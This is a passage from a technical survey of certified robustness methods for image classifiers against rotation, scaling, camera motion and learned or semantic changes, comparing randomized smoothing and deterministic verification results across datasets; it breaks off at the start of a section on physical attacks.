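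*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) presented the first smoothing-based certificates for geometric transformations. The method takes an outer vote over copies of the image rotated by random angles. The label for each copy comes from an inner vote, which adds pixel noise to the copy many times and returns a label only if that label is certain to stay the same within a distance E.

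Let T(x, β) be the image x rotated by β. If the attacker's angle is γ and the random angle is β, the method needs

‖T(T(x, γ), β) − T(x, γ + β)‖ ≤ E.

The inner vote then gives the same label to the image rotated twice and the image rotated once. Rotations therefore add exactly in their effect on the label, and the radius formula for additive transformations applies to the angle. Fischer and colleagues call the distance on the left the interpolation error, but Li and colleagues use that name in TSS for a different distance, so "double-rotation error" is clearer here.

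A limit E that held for every random angle would be very large, so the method allows it to fail with a small probability ρ, which is 0.001 in the experiments. For angle noise σ and vote share p, the certified angle is then σ·Φ⁻¹(p − ρ).

In the inner vote on CIFAR-10, E was 0.55 and the pixel noise 0.3, so a rotated copy counts towards a label only if that label receives at least 96.7% of the noisy votes. Fischer and colleagues reduce the error by blacking out everything outside a central circle and blurring the image slightly before classification.

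Nesting also multiplies the computation. With 50 rotations and 15,000 noisy copies of each, a CIFAR-10 image needs 750,000 evaluations of the network, which took 90 seconds. Even if all 50 rotations receive the same label, the statistical test only establishes a vote share of about 89%, which limits the certified angle to about 38° for σ = 30°. Using 200 rotations raises the limit to about 57° and certified accuracy at 30° from 19% to 25%, but increases the time to 351 seconds.

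### Three kinds of guarantee

Fischer and colleagues offer several variants that obtain E in different ways. BaseSPT ignores the double-rotation error, so it gives no certificate, but it is still a useful defence. When they tried 100 random rotations of up to 30° per image and kept the most damaging, a standard CIFAR-10 network scored 26% and its smoothed version 85%. On ImageNet the figures were 56% and 76%. Both classifiers were tested on the same attacked images, which were apparently chosen to mislead the base classifier, so an attack aimed at the smoothed one might do more damage.

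DistSPT estimates E from data in one of two ways. The first chooses a single E using training images and then measures the share of images for which it holds. The guarantee covers only that share, and nobody can tell from a new image whether it is covered. The second computes a separate, usually smaller E for each test image. This requires the unrotated original, so it can certify a test set but not an image that an attacker may already have rotated.

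The table gives certified accuracy (in %) for DistSPT with 200 rotations per image on MNIST and 50 on the other datasets. The times for a shared E leave out the initial estimate, which the program makes only once.

| Data | Choice of E | Images for which E holds | Certified at 10° | Certified at 30° | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | shared | 99% | 88 | 85 | 22 |
| MNIST | per image | each tested image | 92 | 90 | 74 |
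| CIFAR-10 | shared | 99% | 28 | 19 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | per image | each tested image | 30 | 22 | 174 |
| ImageNet | shared, 0.95 | 75% | 24 | 12 | 100 |
| ImageNet | shared, 1.35 | 99% | 12 | 6 | 100 |
| ImageNet | per image | each tested image | 25 | 11 | 866 |

Raising E on ImageNet from 0.95 to 1.35 extends the guarantee from 75% to 99% of images but halves the certified accuracy at 30°, because the inner vote must then be robust to larger differences. On a simplified ImageNet with ten classes, certified accuracy at 30° was 50% with the same E of 1.35. The main obstacle on the full ImageNet is therefore the network's much lower accuracy under strong pixel noise rather than image size.

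All the ImageNet figures also represent weaker guarantees than the others. Finding the largest error over all the attacker's angles took too long on large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error over ten random angles. Formally, these certificates hold only against random attacks, not against an attacker who chooses the worst angle. The figures in the table come from a corrected version of the paper, which replaced results affected by a programming error.

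IndivSPT gives the strongest guarantee. Given only an image that may already be rotated, it certifies that the original would have received the same label. It does this by computing which originals could have produced the image. For example, suppose a pixel in the received image has the value 0.9, and one original pixel contributed at least 80% of its interpolation weight. The other source pixels have unknown values between 0 and 1, so together they contributed at most 0.2. The original pixel must then lie between (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875 and 1.

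The program repeats this for every pixel and every nearby source position, intersects the resulting intervals, and uses the narrower intervals to tighten one another over ten more rounds. It also splits the range of possible angles into pieces. If a piece leaves some pixel with no possible value, the attacker cannot have used any angle in that piece, so the program discards it. The program then computes a limit on the double-rotation error from the remaining originals.

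On MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, the classifier was correct on 82% of attacked images, and for 81%, IndivSPT certified that the label matched the original image's label. This took about 25 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent on the votes. With shifts of up to one pixel, the classifier was correct on 75% of attacked images, and IndivSPT certified 59%, taking 34 seconds per image. The intervals lose too much precision on larger images, so Fischer and colleagues report results only for MNIST.

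### Certifying the angles between samples

Li and colleagues avoid the double-rotation error by not using random rotations. For rotation and scaling, the TSS classifier votes only over copies of the image with pixel noise added. To certify a range of angles from a to b, TSS rotates the image to each angle on a grid, and the radius around each rotated image covers the gap to the next.

1. The program chooses N evenly spaced angles and rotates the original image by each of them.
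2. It estimates the vote share pᵢ of the correct label for each rotated image under pixel noise σ. This gives a radius Rᵢ = σ·Φ⁻¹(pᵢ), within which the label cannot change.
3. It computes an upper limit M on the interpolation error, which is the largest distance from the image at any angle in the range to the nearest sampled image.
4. It certifies the original image if M is smaller than the smallest Rᵢ.

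If the condition holds, the image at every angle lies within the safe radius of a sampled image. The attacker's image and the sampled images have each been interpolated only once, so the proof doesn't involve comparing an image rotated once with one rotated twice.

The third step must cover infinitely many angles, and it does so by sampling on a second level. The program places n finer angles in each gap between two neighbouring sampled angles. At each finer angle it computes the squared distance to the images at both ends of the gap. For two neighbouring fine angles, it averages their squared distances to each end, takes the smaller of the two averages and adds

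L · (b − a) / ((N − 1)(n − 1)),

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the squared distance. The fraction is the spacing of the fine angles. The largest result over the whole range is a limit on M². The averaging rule used earlier for margins would require only half of the added term, so this limit errs on the safe side.

For rotation, Li and colleagues prove that L can be the sum of 2·d·Δ·m over all pixels and colour channels. Here d is the pixel's distance from the centre, Δ is the largest difference between neighbouring source pixels along its path, and m is the largest value along that path. A pixel far from the centre moves quickly across the source image, and its value changes fastest where it crosses a strong edge. The formula relies on the blacked-out corners.

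Sampling angles at two levels greatly reduces the number of votes needed. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 sampled angles, with 200 fine angles in each gap. Only the 556 rotated images go through the network, with up to 10,000 noisy copies of each. The roughly 111,000 fine angles need only rotations and subtractions, which took less than two seconds per image. Because M does not depend on the network, it can be computed once for a test set and reused for other classifiers.

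With pixel noise of 0.25 and a lowest vote share of 0.99 across the sampled angles, the smallest radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If the squared distances contribute 0.20 to M² and the Lipschitz term adds 0.05, then M = √0.25 = 0.50, which is below the smallest radius, so the certificate holds. If the vote share at one sampled angle were 0.97, the smallest radius would be 0.47 and the certificate would fail.

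Sampling more angles can make certification possible. Doubling their number roughly halves the distances, so their squares fall to about 0.05, and the Lipschitz term falls to about 0.025. M is then 0.27, and a vote share of 0.87 is enough, but the method needs twice as many votes.

To limit this computation, the program stops collecting votes on a rotated image as soon as its radius is certain to exceed M, and abandons the original image as soon as one angle fails. Li and colleagues report that certification typically takes under 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

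The certificate starts from the unrotated original, as in DistSPT with a separate E for each image. It shows that a test image would keep its label at every angle in the range. A deployed system that receives a rotated image doesn't have the original, so it cannot run the same check and has to rely on the certified accuracy measured on similar images.

TSS also covers rotation or scaling combined with a brightness change and a small amount of adversarial pixel noise, for an attacker who does not perform the rotation precisely. The pixel noise needs little extra theory. If it moves the image by at most 0.05, M + 0.05 must stay below the smallest radius. In the example, M + 0.05 is 0.55, which is still below the smallest radius of 0.58.

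### What the proof costs on ImageNet

The table compares the TSS classifiers with undefended networks of the same architecture, on 500 images per dataset. The attacks are those described for brightness and blur. All figures are percentages except the limit on pixel noise, which is a distance.

| Data and range | Certified | TSS: attacked | Undefended: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 97.4 | 98.2 | 11.0 |
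| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 58.8 | 67.0 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, the same with pixel noise up to 0.05 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 23.4 | 36.0 | 8.8 |
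| ImageNet, the same with pixel noise up to 0.05 | 22.6 | 35.6 | 4.8 |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for rotations within 30° is three times the undefended network's accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, however, the undefended network scored higher than the certified one under adaptive attack with scaling alone (49.8% versus 36.4%), and the two scored the same with rotation alone.

In the scaling experiment, the certified classifier's clean accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network. The certified classifier is about as accurate on unaltered photographs as the undefended network is on photographs scaled to fool it. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or scaling is too weak to damage an ImageNet network much, while certification lowers clean accuracy.

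Most of that loss probably comes from the pixel noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The brightness certificate needed no pixel noise and lowered clean accuracy by only two points. For rotation, reducing the noise to 0.25 raised clean accuracy from 46.2% to 55.6% but lowered certified accuracy from 30.4% to 9.8%. Increasing it to 1.0 lowered both, to 32.2% and 20.0%. Halving the noise halves the radius for a given vote share, so noise of 0.25 might certify more images with a denser grid of angles, though this would require more votes.

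Someone who expects only changes of scale therefore gives up about 13 points of measured worst-case accuracy in return for a guarantee on 26.4% of images. The undefended network's 49.8% is unproven but unlikely to be far off, because scaling has a single parameter and up to 100 trials would probably find a damaging value. Worst-of-10 training is another option without a proof. It made ImageNet networks more robust to rotations and shifts without lowering clean accuracy.

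The certified classifier handles combined changes better than the undefended network. Adding brightness changes to scaling reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 49.8% to 8.8%, but the certified classifier's only from 36.4% to 36.0%. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the brightness changes again produce pixel values outside the range of stored photographs.

### Adding noise to coordinates

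Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, add the noise to the positions from which pixels take their values. A deformation assigns a displacement to every pixel, and for rotation one angle determines all the displacements. The smoothed classifier averages the base classifier's output over random changes of that angle, drawn evenly from −λ to λ. If p and q are the average scores of the two leading labels, the label stays the same for every angle θ with

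|θ| < λ·(p − q).

Moving the window of random angles by θ replaces a share |θ|/(2λ) of them. The leading label's probability p can fall, and its rival's probability q can rise, by at most that share, so the gap between them shrinks by at most |θ|/λ. With λ = 30°, p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the certificate covers rotations of up to 27°.

The formula has no interpolation term because the theorem adds the attacker's angle to the random angle before the program interpolates, so the program transforms the original image only once. This fits a system that holds the original and receives the angle separately, such as a simulator whose settings an attacker controls. A classifier that receives an already rotated file has to interpolate again, and the theorem does not cover the resulting difference in the image.

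Alfarra and colleagues report high certified accuracies. For rotations within 10°, they reach 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on ImageNet. For scaling, they reach 90.3% on CIFAR-10 within 20% and 42.8% on ImageNet within 15%. The corresponding TSS figure for CIFAR-10 rotation is 70.6%, but part of the difference arises because Alfarra and colleagues make a claim that is easier to prove. They state that their results are not directly comparable with those of TSS or Fischer and colleagues, because the attacker has different powers. They also report the best result over several noise levels for each range, which raises the figures somewhat.

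The method handles combinations of transformations without a new proof. Six numbers describe any mixture of rotation, scaling, shear and shift. Adding Gaussian noise to all six certifies every mixture within a single radius. A single CIFAR-10 network reached 50.4% for combinations of rotations within 10°, scaling within 20% and shifts of up to 5 pixels.

A more general version adds independent noise to every pixel's displacement and covers any distortion, including one that affects only part of the image. It certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2 pixels, but this radius limits the combined displacement of all 1,024 pixels. If they all shift by the same amount, each can move only 2/√1024, or a sixteenth of a pixel.

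General Lipschitz, the method that Korzh and colleagues applied to brightness, contrast and gamma correction, instead assumes that the transformation is resolvable, which excludes rotation and scaling. Without that assumption, the distribution of transformed images may change abruptly with the attacker's parameter, so the method may be unable to limit how fast the vote share falls. Korzh and colleagues leave transformations that involve interpolation to future work. *GSmooth* (2022) addressed such transformations with a network that approximates them.

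### Smoothing research in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on smoothing applies to rotation mostly indirectly. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the number of noisy copies required, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, as a challenge for smoothing in general. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to make certification faster. Fischer and colleagues expected any progress on pixel-noise certificates to improve their method directly, and the same applies to TSS because both methods rely on a radius under pixel noise.

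*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) smooths over changes of viewpoint by generating views of the object in a radar image from other positions and combining the classifier's answers. Accuracy stayed high under pixel-noise attacks that quickly defeated the undefended classifier, and accuracy on clean images rose. Generating the views takes more computation than adding noise. The results cover only particular attacks on pixels, so they do not establish a certified range of viewpoints.

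The clearest recent advance for rotation is Super-DeepG, a deterministic 2026 tool from Cohen and colleagues. It certifies geometric changes more precisely and efficiently than earlier verifiers, without smoothing. The strength of smoothing is still that it works on large networks of any design, which is why *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* ranks it as the leading approach to certification.

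## Guarantees for camera motion and for changes without a formula

Rotating or rescaling a photograph rearranges a flat picture, but when the camera moves, the new picture also depends on the distance to each object in the scene, which the photograph does not record. Snow and shadow are harder still, because no formula turns the clear photograph into the changed one. Researchers have certified classifiers against both kinds of change, but each proof relies on a model of the scene or of the change.

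### Turning a picture and moving a camera

In the pinhole camera model, a point X metres to the side of the viewing axis and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves t metres sideways, the point shifts by f·t/Z pixels. With f = 500, a move of 10 cm shifts an object 2 m away by 25 pixels and an object 20 m away by 2.5 pixels. The near object slides across the far one, covering one part of it and uncovering another that has no pixels in the original photograph.

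Turning the camera on the spot reveals new parts of the scene only at the edges of the frame, because each pixel records light from one direction and a turn affects near and far points alike. Turning also distorts shapes in the image, unless the camera rolls around its viewing axis, which only rotates the image.

Depth also causes no trouble if everything in view lies on one flat surface, such as a runway, because the surface's position fixes the distance of every point. The mapping between two views of a flat surface is called a homography. For one camera in two positions it is the 3 × 3 matrix

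H = K · (R − t·nᵀ/d) · K⁻¹,

where R is the camera's rotation, t its movement, n the direction at right angles to the surface and d the surface's distance. K contains the focal length and the image centre. To move a pixel (u₀, v₀), the program multiplies H by (u₀, v₀, 1) and divides the first two results by the third:

u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃).

The formula for v uses the second row of H in the numerator. The division produces perspective, which makes near parts look larger. If the bottom row of H is (0, 0, 1), the division has no effect and the homography is an affine transformation, a combination of rotation, scaling, shear and shift.

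Yaw means turning the camera to the left or right. The movement t is then zero, so n and d drop out and the formula holds for a scene of any shape. Let a pixel lie a pixels to the right of the image centre and b pixels below it. After a yaw of ψ, its value comes from the source point

a₀ = f·(f sin ψ + a cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ), b₀ = f·b / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ).

With f = 100 and a yaw of 5°, the source point of the central pixel lies 8.7 pixels to its right. The shift is 9.3 pixels for a pixel 20 to the right of the centre and 8.9 for one 20 to the left. The height also changes: for pixels in those two columns that are 10 below the centre, the source point is 10.2 pixels below it on the right and 9.9 on the left. As the yaw grows, each source point moves along a curve through the original picture, and the pixel brightens and darkens as the point crosses light and dark areas.

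### Pixel bounds for six camera motions

In May 2026, Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, extended deterministic certificates to homographies. Their method uses the piecewise-linear pixel bounds that Batten and colleagues developed for flat transformations.

To make these bounds sound, the program needs a limit on how fast a pixel can change, which is the speed of its source point multiplied by the steepness of the picture there. For yaw, the horizontal speed is

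f·(f² + a²) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)².

For a = 20 and f = 100, the horizontal speed is 1.8 pixels per degree at 0° and 1.9 at 5°. If the values of neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.5, horizontal movement changes the pixel value by at most 0.95 per degree in that range. The speed becomes infinite where the denominator reaches zero, but in the experiments this happened only at yaw angles between 72° and 90°, far outside the certified ranges.

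Durand and colleagues also made the calculation faster. For flat rotations of 5°, which the older method also handles, the time fell from 87.6 to 7.0 seconds on MNIST and from 910 to 99 seconds on CIFAR-10. The area between the bounds shrank by 1% or less at 5° and by up to 7% at 20°.

They then tested networks from a verification competition on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign photographs. They used the Venus solver, as Batten and colleagues had. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

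| Camera motion | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0° to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 0° to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0° to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The ranges cover only one direction, and the effect of each angle depends on the focal length. Images of handwritten digits have no associated camera, so Durand and colleagues chose a focal length for each dataset. The 72° limit implies a focal length of about one and a half image widths. At that focal length, a yaw of 5° moves the middle of the image by roughly 13% of the image's width, or nearly 4 pixels on MNIST. This is about twice the largest shift in the DeepG experiments, so the low figures for yaw are less surprising than the small angle suggests.

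The certified share falls sharply as the range grows. On MNIST, it was 76% for yaw up to 1°, 57% up to 3°, 25% up to 5° and zero up to 10°. Durand and colleagues name parameter splitting as the usual remedy, but they appear to have certified each range without it. Splitting might therefore raise these figures considerably, as it did for flat rotation.

They attribute the high figures for roll and sideways motion to both being affine in their setting, since training often includes affine changes. This can only be part of the explanation, because vertical motion is also affine in their formulas (it stretches the picture along one axis), but only 24% of the CIFAR-10 images were certified against it.

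### What a missing certificate means

These percentages are not error rates, because a wrong label may belong to an image that the camera motion can't produce. Venus's result is exact for the set of images it receives, but, as with flat transformations, that set includes such images. Proving an error would require finding a camera angle, transforming the image by it and checking that the network mislabels the result. Durand and colleagues say their results reveal vulnerabilities, but they report certified shares without the accuracy under a search over the same ranges, so the number of real failures is unknown.

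The traffic sign results are the hardest to interpret. Of the 600 combinations of image and motion, 178 ran out of time, and the average verification took almost an hour and a half. Earlier work had found that these networks fail under small pixel noise. Any looseness in the pixel bounds allows a little noise of that kind, so the proof could fail even if no camera motion changes the label.

The same caution applies to a network that detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach. Durand and colleagues certified 16% of its test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sideways shift of 10 cm moves a runway that is 500 m away by a fifth of a pixel in the image. It would be surprising if such a small shift changed the network's answer, so most of the other 84% may well be images that the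 network labels correctly from both positions. The network had no robustness training, and certified training could make its images easier to certify.

A successful proof depends on several assumptions:

- The lens is known, so that software can remove its distortion.
- No object blocks the view of the surface from any of the camera positions.
- For shifts, the scene is flat and its position relative to the camera is known. Pure rotations do not need this.
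- The padding stands in for scenery that enters at the edge of the frame, which a real camera would see.

For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, replacing black padding with a mirror image raised the certified share from 34% to 42%. Mirror padding made no difference on the traffic signs.

The published formulas for camera shifts assume more than a flat scene. They place the surface on the ground below a level camera, which suits a road marking. When the camera moves sideways, nearby ground slides further across the picture than distant ground, so the picture shears. The formula also moves the upper half of the picture in the opposite direction to the lower half. A traffic sign facing the camera would slide evenly. The rows for forward, sideways and vertical motion therefore describe distortions that an upright sign would not undergo.

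### Voting over camera positions

A stored three-dimensional model of the scene removes the need for a flat surface. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a point cloud, which is a dense set of coloured points recorded throughout a room. To draw the view from a given position, the program projects all the points and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands on it, so near objects correctly hide far ones.

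The program redraws every view from the points instead of transforming an earlier picture. Moving the camera twice therefore gives exactly the same image as one combined move, and camera motion is resolvable in the sense of *TSS*. The smoothed classifier votes over views from random positions. For shifts t and a rotation θ around a fixed axis, it keeps its label if

√( (θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p),

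where p is again the vote share of the leading label and each σ is the spread of the random motion. If the camera moves randomly along its viewing axis with a spread of 10 cm, a vote share above 84.1% certifies every move of up to 10 cm.

The tests used MetaRoom, a simulated room in which one of 20 objects stands on a table. The results table gives percentages for a ResNet-50 trained on randomly moved views, with a separate network for each motion. "Attacked" is the accuracy when the network has to be right at all 100 positions tested across the range. Each certificate uses 1,000 votes and holds with 99% confidence.

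| Motion | Range | Single view: attacked | Vote: attacked | Vote: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and back | ±10 cm | 77.5 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 63.3 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Vertical | ±5 cm | 84.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
| Roll | ±7° | 86.7 | 91.7 | 88.3 |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 85.0 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 93.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 |

In every row, the certified accuracy of the vote is higher than the attacked accuracy of a single view, unlike in the ImageNet results for flat rotation and scaling. But MetaRoom is a much easier task, and its test set appears to have only 120 images, so each figure has a margin of error of up to about 9 points.

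A robot could in principle collect the views for a vote without a point cloud, by moving its camera slightly and taking many photographs. Real views combine exactly as the theorem requires, provided that nothing in the scene changes between shots, but taking 1,000 photographs for each decision is impractical. Hu and colleagues tried ten views per vote on a robot arm with a camera in its hand. Accuracy under shifts of up to 1.25 cm and rotations of up to 2.5° rose by 0.1 to 3.5 points, but they computed no certificates for the arm.

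*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, replaces the random camera positions with pixel noise. The program renders views at evenly spaced positions and votes over noisy copies of each, as *TSS* does for rotation. The guarantee must also cover the positions in between. As the camera moves along one axis, a pixel shows the colour of one point over an interval of positions, then jumps to the colour of another. If the spacing is shorter than the shortest such interval, every pixel in an intermediate view has the same colour as the corresponding pixel in one of the two neighbouring rendered views.

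Each pixel of the intermediate view matches the same pixel in A or B, so the view's squared distances to A and B add up to ‖A − B‖². The smaller distance is therefore at most ‖A − B‖/√2. If neighbouring views differ by 0.8, no intermediate view is more than 0.57 from its nearer neighbour. With pixel noise of 0.5 and a vote share of 90%, the safe radius is 0.64, which is large enough to cover every intermediate view.

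For motion of up to 10 mm along the viewing axis, the new method needed 3,500 views instead of 10,000. It certified 39.2% of images, compared with 49.1% for the old method. The abstract's "approximately 80% certified accuracy" is the first figure as a share of the second. Without a separate network that removes noise before classification, the new method certified only 22.3%. In the 2022 study, the old method had certified 81.7% over ten times the range. In the later comparison, Hu and colleagues gave both methods the same base classifiers, trained for pixel noise. This probably put the old method at a disadvantage, and its lead could be larger with networks trained for moved views.

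Another version needs only the points visible from one position, which a depth camera can supply. It certified 40.0% using 5,900 views, but it assumes that no hidden part of the scene comes into view in front of the visible points. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their drawing method may differ from real imaging and that they did not validate the certificates in the real world.

Deterministic verification is also possible with a point cloud. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* computes linear bounds for all pixels from densely spaced views and passes them to a standard verifier. Over small ranges, it needed less computation than smoothing, but these ranges can be very small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included MetaRoom with networks of four and six layers, images of 32 × 56 pixels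 and camera shifts of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre, while the smoothing certificates cover shifts 10,000 times as large.

### Bounding everything a renderer can draw

Gaussian splatting represents a scene more compactly, as a collection of soft coloured blobs that a program fits to photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025; a different Li from the author of *TSS*) introduces AbstractSplat, a tool that computes lower and upper limits for every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions and angles.

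The renderer moves each blob into the camera's coordinates, projects it onto the image, calculates its opacity at each pixel, and blends the colours. CROWN can bound most of these steps directly. Blending is harder because a renderer normally sorts the blobs by depth, and the order may change as the camera moves. Allowing every order gives loose bounds. For example, if a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front, the bounds allow all three colours at full strength at once, so they include white.

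AbstractSplat avoids sorting by writing the blend as

pixel colour = Σᵢ cᵢ·aᵢ · Πⱼ ( 1 − aⱼ·[blob j is in front of blob i] ),

where c is a blob's colour, a its opacity at that pixel, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a white and a black blob, each with opacity 0.6, overlap against a black background. The pixel is 0.6 if the white blob is in front and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if it is behind. If the order is uncertain, the formula gives exactly these two limits.

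The tool handled scenes with about 750,000 blobs. It was 2 to 14 times as fast as an earlier method that worked on scenes made of triangles and covered camera shifts but not rotations. In a second paper with the main title *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) carried the pixel limits through neural networks, including classifiers and networks that estimate the camera's position. Huang and colleagues cite a related 2026 method by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, which bounds the camera position that a system estimates from its images.

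These limits hold for every picture the renderer can draw from the stored scene. The proof covers a photograph only if the photograph also lies within them. A photograph may fall outside them if the stored scene has a blob of slightly the wrong colour or lacks a reflection, or if a chair has been moved.

### Weather, shadow and learned models of change

Unlike a rotation or a shift, snow and fog have no short list of parameters. Wong and Kolter (2021), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, therefore learned such changes from pairs of images showing the same scene before and after. They trained a generator g(x, z) that turns an image x and a short list of numbers z into a changed image. The learned perturbation set contains every g(x, z) for which the norm of z is at most a chosen radius. Smoothing over z then certifies the classifier against the whole set. They applied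 the method to common image corruptions and changes in lighting.

The certificate covers only images that the generator g can produce, so it guarantees nothing about a picture of real snow that g cannot generate. Researchers can measure how close these images come to held-out real ones, but the result applies only to the held-out images, not to every future snowfall.

Resistance to pixel noise could, in principle, extend the guarantee from generated images to real ones. This requires every real image to lie within distance e of some generated image, and the classifier's label to stay the same within e of each generated image. Meeting both conditions is difficult because the distances are large. An average error of only 0.02 per pixel value gives a distance of at least 7.8 on a 224 × 224 colour image, more than 15 times the radius of 0.5 at which smoothing certified about half of the ImageNet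 images.

*GSmooth*, the 2022 method for transformations that are not resolvable, uses a network to imitate a known program, such as one that applies zoom blur or pixelation. Training pairs are then easy to produce. The imitation network, called a surrogate, has the form

τ(θ, x) = H( F₁(θ) + F₂(x) ),

where F₁ encodes the strength θ of the change, F₂ encodes the image and H turns their sum into the changed picture. Because strength and image meet only in a sum, the smoothed classifier can add noise at that point as well as to θ. The extra noise covers the part of the change that does not combine like brightness.

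The price appears in a factor M that divides the certified radius:

M = max √( 1 + ‖∂F₂(y_ξ)/∂ξ − ∂F₁(θ)/∂θ‖² ),

where y_ξ is the image after an attack of strength ξ. The difference inside measures how far an attack and a random change are from simply adding up. If it is zero, M is 1 and nothing is lost. If its largest size is 1.73, M is 2 and the radius halves. With the same noise of 0.5 in both places and a vote share of 95%, the certified strength would fall from 0.82 to 0.41.

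This factor must be the true maximum over all permitted strengths. A search that stops too early underestimates it, and the guarantee may then be false. GeoRobust's estimated Lipschitz constant carries the same risk.

*GSmooth* also includes a bound on the surrogate's error and concludes that its effect is negligible in practice. A strict proof would need a limit on that error for every image and strength, but testing measures it only on samples. Even a perfect surrogate would only reproduce the blur program, which may behave differently from a real lens or real weather.

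### Certificates along a direction in an embedding space

Two papers from 2026 define the change inside a learned representation. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, worked with CLIP, a model that converts both images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, all of length 1. It labels an image by finding the class description whose embedding is most similar. (This is again a different Yang from the one behind Certified Geometric Training.)

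The user describes a change with two sentences, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. The method splits the image's embedding into a part within the plane and a part at right angles to it, then turns only the part within the plane, by an angle φ. The margin between two labels becomes

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

with numbers A, B and C that follow directly from the embeddings. Every angle at which the label can change is a solution of m(φ) = 0, so no search or sampling is necessary. If A = 0.03, B = −0.04 and C = 0, the label holds from 0° up to 36.9°. For one photograph of a gyoza, the label held for 77% of the way to "triangular" and then became "samosa".

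The result is exact for this path through the embedding space, but the image encoder never processes a picture of a triangular gyoza. The embedding of a real picture may lie off the path, where the certificate does not apply. Yang and colleagues therefore add a tolerance δ. The label does not change for any embedding within δ of the path if its margin over each rival label exceeds δ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings.

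The user chooses δ, and Yang and colleagues leave measuring it on real images to future work. They assume that δ is at least the distance between an image and a sentence that matches it. The margin cannot exceed the distance between the two labels' embeddings, so a δ of 1 or more certifies nothing. An image and a sentence with a similarity of 0.5 are at distance 1, and matching pairs in CLIP typically have a lower similarity, which puts them farther apart.

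They also fitted paths to sequences of real photographs and compared them with their own path, measuring the share of each path over which the label stayed the same. When the change was described in words, the average difference was 8 percentage points for car viewpoint and 27 for aircraft viewpoint. The difference was zero in several other tests, but they note that this can happen simply because the label never changed along the fitted path. CLIP itself ordered the photographs, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

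Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, certified classifiers in the latent space of an image generator, the space of number lists from which it draws pictures. They call random changes to these lists "geometric", although the changes have nothing to do with rotating or shifting an image. Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives the usual radius, measured in the latent space. A second certificate covers named attributes, 15 for birds and 18 for a set of everyday objects and animals. The program switches attributes on or off at random, draws the resulting pictures and proves that switching any combination of attributes, up to a certain number, cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer.

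Zhang and colleagues used the generator to compare ordinary classifiers with ones that first predict human-readable attributes, and they do not claim universal guarantees. Which type had the larger certified radius depended on the task. All the certified pictures come from the generator, so to apply the method to a photograph of a real bird, someone would first have to find a latent list that reproduces it. Any difference between the photograph and the generated copy would fall outside the proof. An attribute switch may also not do what its name suggests. If "red wing" also changes the background, the certificate covers that combined change, and a real bird with a red wing against the old background may get a different label.

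## What the guarantees cover when the attack is physical

A classifier can misread an unaltered road sign seen at an awkward angle or in poor light, whether by chance or because someone chose the moment or moved the camera. It can also misread a sign that someone has altered with a sticker, a printed pattern or projected light. Certificates for rotation, brightness or camera motion cover only the first case, and only if the real change fits the transformation model used in the proof.

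### Ordinary objects in unlucky conditions

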